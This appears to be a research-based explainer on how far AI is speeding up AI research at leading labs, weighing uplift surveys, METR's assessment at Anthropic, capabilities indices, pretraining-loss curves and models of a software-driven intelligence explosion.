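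Training is another concern. He and colleagues cite research showing that the ability to check and correct AI output is still concentrated among experienced developers, and that relying on AI can erode it. Those developers presumably learned much of this skill by doing the tasks that agents now do. They also learned from each other's reviews, and a developer learns nothing from an approval without comment.

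Researchers also ask each other for less help. At OpenAI, they now post less in one of the main channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as progress because specialists can spend the time improving other systems. An Anthropic employee said that small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness" between colleagues. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration".

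### If agents could also choose the experiments

If agents learned to choose experiments and interpret the results reliably, they could take over much of the remaining 20 hours in the example. Suppose they did 15 of those hours of work ten times faster and left five hours of supervision to people. The project would take 14.5 hours, about 6.9 times faster than before automation, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 20 times. Supervision would then take up about a third of the project, so companies would have a strong reason to cut that too.

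If AI ran a "virtual lab", Anthropic expects that people would put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying its work, and that the supply of compute would determine how fast research moved. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that many employees of AI companies expect their own jobs to be automated soon, though they disagree widely about when, and that some considered the end of 2026 plausible.

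Supervision differs from the rest of the job because a company may want a person to do it even when an AI would be faster. But the person in that role may not contribute much. At the software company that doubled its output, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting after it.

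## How much faster AI progress has become

AI can make researchers several times more productive without making the models they build improve several times faster. Researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and some of the progress from one model to the next comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas. Estimates of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' productivity, ranged from about 1.5 to 4 at AI companies in the first half of 2026. Overall acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, is usually lower. The best outside estimate of overall acceleration, which METR made at Anthropic in autumn 2026, is about 2.

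### From faster researchers to faster progress

A simple formula connects the two quantities:

progress = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

Progress here means the pace of improvement, and each input is expressed as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If compute stays the same and labour becomes *L* times as productive, the pace rises by a factor of *L*^*a*. Nobody has measured *a* directly, but an estimate of the *L* needed to double the pace implies that *a* = ln 2 / ln *L*.

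| Labour needed to double the pace | Implied *a* | Pace with 4 times the labour | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.15 times | Kwa, of METR |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times | Redwood Research |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times | AI Futures Project |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times | Anthropic |

The last row comes from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had reported being roughly four times as productive, and Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through such gains would take about ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that figure. It also gives the estimate for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

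Redwood Research estimates the pace of research on algorithms as labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, so four times the labour makes this research about 2.15 times as fast. It assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. Only the progress from algorithms speeds up, so the overall pace is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast as before. To double the overall pace, research on algorithms would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. Kwa uses the same exponent but leaves out the contribution of larger training runs, so in his estimate doubling the pace takes only 3.5 times the labour.

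Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent. Doubling overall progress would take about 3.7 times the labour at 0.7 and about 21 times at 0.3. Anthropic's figure of 40 times is well above both. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic may only have meant that its survey would need to show a 40-fold gain, not that labour would need to increase 40-fold.

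A survey answer is hard to put into the formula because "four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research wants to know how much faster everyone would have to think, talk, write and code without AI to be as useful as they are now with it. Speeding everyone up by some multiple is worth more than increasing the staff by the same multiple, since a project with ten times the staff rarely finishes in a tenth of the time. A respondent may instead have estimated how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which gives a higher number if they did some of those tasks only because they had AI.

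In April, Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the true speedup at Anthropic was about 1.55 times. By its formula, that would make overall progress only about 18% faster. METR (2026) also doubted a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### The capabilities index as a measure of pace

Another approach is to ignore labour and measure how quickly the models improve. Single benchmarks are poor for this because models soon reach the maximum score. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. In its basic form, the method estimates a model's score on a benchmark as

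score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't need scores on every benchmark, and a harder benchmark can be added to the scale once a few models have scores on both it and an older one.

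Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and divides the second slope by the first. The choice of breakpoint can change the result greatly. In Anthropic's April figures, the second slope was 1.86 times the first with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with it one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. With the later breakpoint, the second line covered only about two months and depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

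Doubling the slope also doesn't mean that models become useful twice as fast. Each extra point on this scale multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so a model's score could rise quickly while its judgement about open questions improved slowly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of its figures. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. It also examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took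 no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the staff who took part, so some may not have agreed.

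The public evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from AECI:

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in METR's preferred analysis. The range across methods is wider, and its low end is close to no acceleration, so the index alone isn't enough to establish that the pace doubled.

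According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up in AI progress at about 1.7 times in an earlier report, and including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

Anthropic's view had been close to METR's for some time. Its public risk report of August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. In the same version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up had already passed 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but Anthropic had a reason to care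 about it because a doubling is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. What Anthropic had shared included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list Mowshowitz quotes.

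So METR, an outsider, has seen stronger evidence than the index, but nobody else can check how METR interpreted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that METR doesn't seem to have set out to reach it. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

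### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025, when the models were weaker, and METR credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high since then. Similarly, in April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited human research with the jump to Mythos Preview.

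The 80% figure is much less well supported than the doubling, because METR's reasons for it were redacted (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). One reason that is public is that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This removes one rival explanation but doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

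If the pace of AI progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old level. By Redwood Research's formula, that would take about 4.2 times the labour with compute unchanged. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gets a higher estimate of 4 to 9 times. She reasons that algorithmic progress must have sped up two- to threefold for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of that speedup.

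Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies hired more people and bought more chips each year, which kept progress steady as the easy ideas ran out. When progress goes twice as fast, the easy ideas run out faster, but hiring doesn't speed up to match, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She goes on to extrapolate the trend, and the naive version reaches superintelligence within a year.

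Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own uplift at about 12 times. But people have overestimated such gains before. Without an allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find, Redwood Research's formula implies that a true 12-fold gain would make progress almost three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered plausible. Either the growing difficulty of finding ideas offset much of the gain, as Cotra thinks, or the staff overstated it, and the published evidence doesn't settle which.

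### Chips for experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but companies also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased its experiment compute too. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times the compute. If it does, research on algorithms goes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

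The argument also makes a doubling easier to believe. In Redwood Research's formula, doubling overall progress takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times if experiment compute grows by the same factor as labour. Kwa's July estimate of uplift at Anthropic was also about 2.5, so a doubling would not require researchers to be anywhere near ten times as productive.

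But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what Anthropic had reason to do, not from a record of what it did. Kwa notes that compute was already tripling every year, which multiplies total research effort by about 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. Compute was growing quickly during the earlier period too, so the extra chips could explain faster progress only if they made compute grow faster than before. Chips are also scarce, and every chip moved to experiments is one fewer for training models or serving customers.

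Even if Tadepalli is right about the chips, AI may be part of the reason Anthropic bought them. The company would have had much less reason to buy them if its researchers couldn't think of enough experiments to run. The distinction between chips and AI matters more for the future, because a company needs chips to run more copies of a model, and a speed-up that depends on both chips and AI is easier to interrupt.

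### Reinforcement learning, arriving late

A different objection starts from an earlier speed-up. In 2024, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length before they answer, and the slope of the public index for the best models roughly doubled. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that is still being updated, breaks the index down by company. The earlier speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

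Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of the time were not good enough. The two companies each had one doubling, about a year apart, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause from the first. The simplest explanation would be that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later than the other company did.

This is the most serious challenge to METR's attribution, since it explains both the size of the change and its timing. It also fits METR's own view that factors other than AI helped at first. But METR examined Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed the current pace mostly to AI. Readers can't check that judgement without the redacted evidence.

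If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up, the pace should fall back, but if AI's help with research caused it, better models should keep the pace up or raise it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found that models' time horizons had been growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A company can multiply the compute it uses for a method many times in a year if the method takes up 1% of its total, but not if it already takes up half.

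### One jump, or a steeper line?

Mythos Preview was unusually strong, and a single large jump can make a fitted line look steeper. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend.

The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways, including one that separates the Mythos models from the Opus models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. This would still be a considerable acceleration, though smaller than METR's 1.9, and the jump might never recur. However, the chart has so few points that a reader could see either a jump or a faster trend in it, and dprkay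 had to guess which family some of the unnamed models belong to.

### The choice of benchmarks

Since AECI relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests, the company's models might have improved on those tests without improving at much else. The change in Anthropic's slope also appears in the public index, as nostalgebraist notes, so the internal tests didn't cause it. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

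Neither index provides much information about work that has no clear answer, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The doubling is evidence about how fast models are improving at tasks like those in TasteVal, but much weaker evidence about whether they are getting better at choosing what to study.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that depends on neither reinforcement learning nor a selection of benchmarks. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

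loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect prediction adds nothing to the loss, so a lower loss is better. Developers measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't affect it.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's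 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis.

The sevenfold increase is so large partly because the old rate was so low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in the published figures, GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models became much more capable during those years, but almost all of the gains came from work done after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index.

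This suggests that the sudden fall came from OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The line bends at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI took ordinary human research that had accumulated unused and applied it all within a few months, on more chips. A company can catch up this way without any help from AI, and the fall should slow down once it has.

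gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. It explains the available facts well, and nothing in the loss figures themselves shows that AI caused the improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, which is a forecast rather than an account of 2026.

The measurement may also be flawed. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions the concern that the early models split text into tokens differently from the later ones, which changes what the average loss per token means. That change happened around GPT-4o, however, so it could distort the flat part of the curve but can't easily explain a bend in 2026.

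Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at the time of the apparent sevenfold speedup in pretraining progress, although one might expect both to. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Earlier progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while the loss stood still, and slower progress in it could now be offsetting the gains from pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its reports.

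Anthropic published its own loss curve the day before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll also quotes Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities with almost no change in loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, with no stall to recover from. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

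The milder bend at the company that never stalled fits gw's explanation. But catching up doesn't explain why that company sped up at all, and its smaller acceleration is easier to reconcile with METR's factor of 2 than with OpenAI's factor of 7.

### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

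Google's report doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. The companies may have handed over different amounts of work to AI, and an average across all of them would partly hide a speed-up at one, as METR's figure of 1.4 does. The indices also differ, and a steady trend at Google could hide a modest gain from AI if ideas were also getting harder to find. But the report is evidence against the idea that heavy use of coding agents automatically doubles the pace of progress. It also shows how much depends on what gets credit for a gain, because Google credited chips when one model rose above the trend.

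A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much weaker than full automation. AI can do a large share of the work behind each gain without making the gains come any faster, so his remark is compatible with the October report. He may also have had newer models in mind. But he gave no measurement of pace, so the October finding is the better evidence until Google publishes one.

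## When faster research would speed itself up further

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a one-off gain, or the better models could raise the pace again. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but good ideas also become harder to find. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires the first effect to outweigh the second for long enough to matter.

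### A loop with a fixed stock of chips

The simplest model of this loop assumes that AI does all the research and that the company's stock of chips is fixed. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, the amount of AI work each chip can do, so a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many automated researchers.

The returns to research, *r*, measure what their effort achieves. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time a doubling takes changes by a factor of

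2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The growth rate changes by the inverse of this, 2^(1 − 1/*r*). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| Returns to research | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, … | Speeds up; all the intervals together sum to about 41 months |
| *r* = 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6, … | Speeds up slowly; the sum is about 110 months |
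| *r* = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, … | Steady growth |
| *r* = 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39, … | Slows down |

With *r* = 2, the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but twice as many researchers do it, so they finish sooner. With *r* = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work, so even twice as many researchers need 16 months.

If *r* is slightly above 1, progress accelerates gradually. With *r* = 2, efficiency has to rise 100-fold before the pace is ten times its starting rate, which takes about three years. With *r* = 1.2, efficiency has to rise a millionfold, which takes more than eight years, and software may reach its limits long before that.

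### Why efficiency never becomes infinite

In the first two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so efficiency would become infinite after 41 or 110 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers use such models for the period of growth that the models may describe well, and expect something to interrupt the process before efficiency becomes infinite.

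One likely obstacle is what Ord calls the generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

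If *r* = 2, the sixth doubling would have to take about two months, but a large training run can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, and more efficient training also gets a new model to a given level sooner. Nobody knows how much time these methods could save.

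If the rounds reach a minimum length but each still adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. Ord therefore sketches an explosion that begins with steady growth at human speed. Growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles at machine speed, then slows as the software approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the limits of neural networks on existing chips, or from a lack of data about skills that people rarely write down. Either could stop an explosion well short of the limits of intelligence.

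### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential early attempt to estimate *r* in 2025. They interpret the historical data as showing that progress in AI software would slow if the research workforce stopped growing. But a workforce that grew along with the software might more than offset the slowdown, so *r* could well be above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced later estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by comparing growth in the number of research papers with the rate of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% credible interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

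Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use these estimates to project a timetable. They assume full automation, no other bottlenecks and a first doubling in 4.5 months, which is roughly today's rate. The pace of progress would then increase tenfold in about 17 months, so five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now.

The direction of this result is more certain than the date. The calculation includes a separate parameter, λ, for how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. Ord explains that economists usually set λ at 1 or less because researchers duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. With the same *r* but λ = 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. If efficiency also started out tripling every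 year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, it would take over three years.

Even the direction depends on how one counts researchers. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a standard component that owes much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, computing by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If computing counts for about two thirds of research input,

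*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold, whereas the paper count gave 1.9. But the second measure leaves out academic research, whose staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise *r*, because the same progress would have come from less growth in inputs.

Other errors could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. The data come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their chip purchases, so some gains that researchers credit to software may have needed the larger training runs. In that case, *r* would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates ignore progress in post-training and in the tools around a model, and counting that progress would make *r* higher.

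Most of these models treat progress as adding more copies of a researcher, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much a chip achieves on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. In its model, that share never reaches 100%, and the number of human researchers stays the same. If the tasks left to humans are essential, running more copies helps less and less, as Amdahl's law implies, and growth increasingly depends on AI learning new tasks.

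### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach and ask whether AI's current help with research is enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. For faster research to speed itself up further, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

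Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If research effort had really increased fourfold over that time, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would have grown by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have multiplied research effort more than ninefold.

So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, especially since a fourfold gain is likely an overestimate. But the 9% average includes early coding agents, which may not have helped at all. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.5, a gain of 10% per point would be enough.

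### When experiments need chips

A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments automated researchers can run. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the following formula, in which labour and compute are multiples of their current levels:

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. In that case, if compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

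| Substitution parameter | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| ρ = −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| ρ = −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| ρ = 0 | 30 times | No limit |

Davidson notes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Even so, a year's progress at the old pace would take less than two weeks. If ρ = −1, any number of researchers could at most double the pace.

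The limit also depends on the assumption of equal weights. With ρ = −0.4, it would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 if compute had a weight of two thirds, and rise to about 16 if compute had a weight of one third.

Compute can weaken the loop even without imposing a limit. When ρ = 0, the formula becomes the one used earlier for Anthropic, with labour and compute each raised to a power. Ho and Whitfill put labour's power at about one third. Extra automated researchers then help only a third as much, which reduces the effective *r* from their original range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop slows down.

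However, more efficient software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips might run twice as many experiments and twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs would grow together, and *r* would not need to shrink.

This works only if researchers can keep their experiments small. Suppose an idea has to be tested at a tenth of the scale of the next big training run. A company with enough research chips for 20 such tests can still run only 20 after an efficiency gain, because it will use the gain to scale up the big run, and the tests will have to grow in proportion.

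Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute by using changes in their relative prices. If one can replace the other, companies will buy more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

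Whitfill and Wu also argue that clever researchers need fewer chips, because they choose better ideas and learn more from small tests. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts on TasteVal with less computing power, which offers some support for this. But TasteVal's problems are too small to show whether good judgement can replace large experiments.

### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

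Researchers at AI companies have some direct knowledge of how much their work depends on chips. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, enough extra chips to run the copies, and the usual growth in compute for training and experiments.

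The five estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

In the formula above, multiplying labour by 900 gives a twofold speedup when ρ = −1 and a twentyfold speedup when ρ is just below zero. The interviews therefore suggest that compute would hold back an automated company considerably, but they don't narrow down ρ much. The comparison is also rough, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast is probably worth more than 30 researchers at normal speed.

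The interviewees disagreed most about how much better the experiments could become. Automated researchers could watch every run, stop the hopeless ones early and remove subtle mistakes, including asking the wrong question. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing them better could help a lot. Another replied that many people are already good at choosing and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve.

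The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they expect faster progress than most researchers do. They answered in March 2024, before coding agents had changed their jobs.

### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

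This creates two problems for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments may miss the best ideas, and the company may be unable to benefit from the ideas it finds. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 200, adds nothing until the company has more chips. If *T* then rises to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

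Real algorithms are less extreme. Hans Gundlach and other researchers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 2.5x a year at the largest scale and 1.5x at small scale. Small models still benefit, but progress is slower, so estimates of *r* from the largest models probably overstate what a company could achieve without more chips.

There may be several ways round this. Researchers can already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. Forethought's interviewees mentioned fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with a little further training, and better harnesses, both of which need relatively little compute. Companies also keep buying chips, so algorithms that are useless today may become useful later. But then the pace would depend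 on how quickly factories deliver chips, and software alone would not be driving the explosion.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but friction uses up part of the gain on each pass through the loop. In *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert expects AI to become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but he expects software systems to remain subject to much the same constraints. He also expects AI to become reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few.

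Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a way to work out how much loss the loop can tolerate. It borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. The equivalent number for AI research is

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The rate at which research gets harder as it advances is σ. When *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round.

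Suppose *a* is 1.5 times σ. If 80% of each gain survives, *R* is 1.2 and the loop amplifies itself despite the losses. If only 60% survives, *R* is 0.9 and the effects of each improvement die away. Lambert's objection holds only if the losses are large enough to bring *R* below 1, and nobody has measured χ.

The losses could also grow if AI produces more code than people can review, because a smaller share of its work may then reach the next model. But a company could reduce the losses by testing and adopting good ideas more efficiently, even if its models stayed the same. *R* can therefore exceed 1 while people remain involved.

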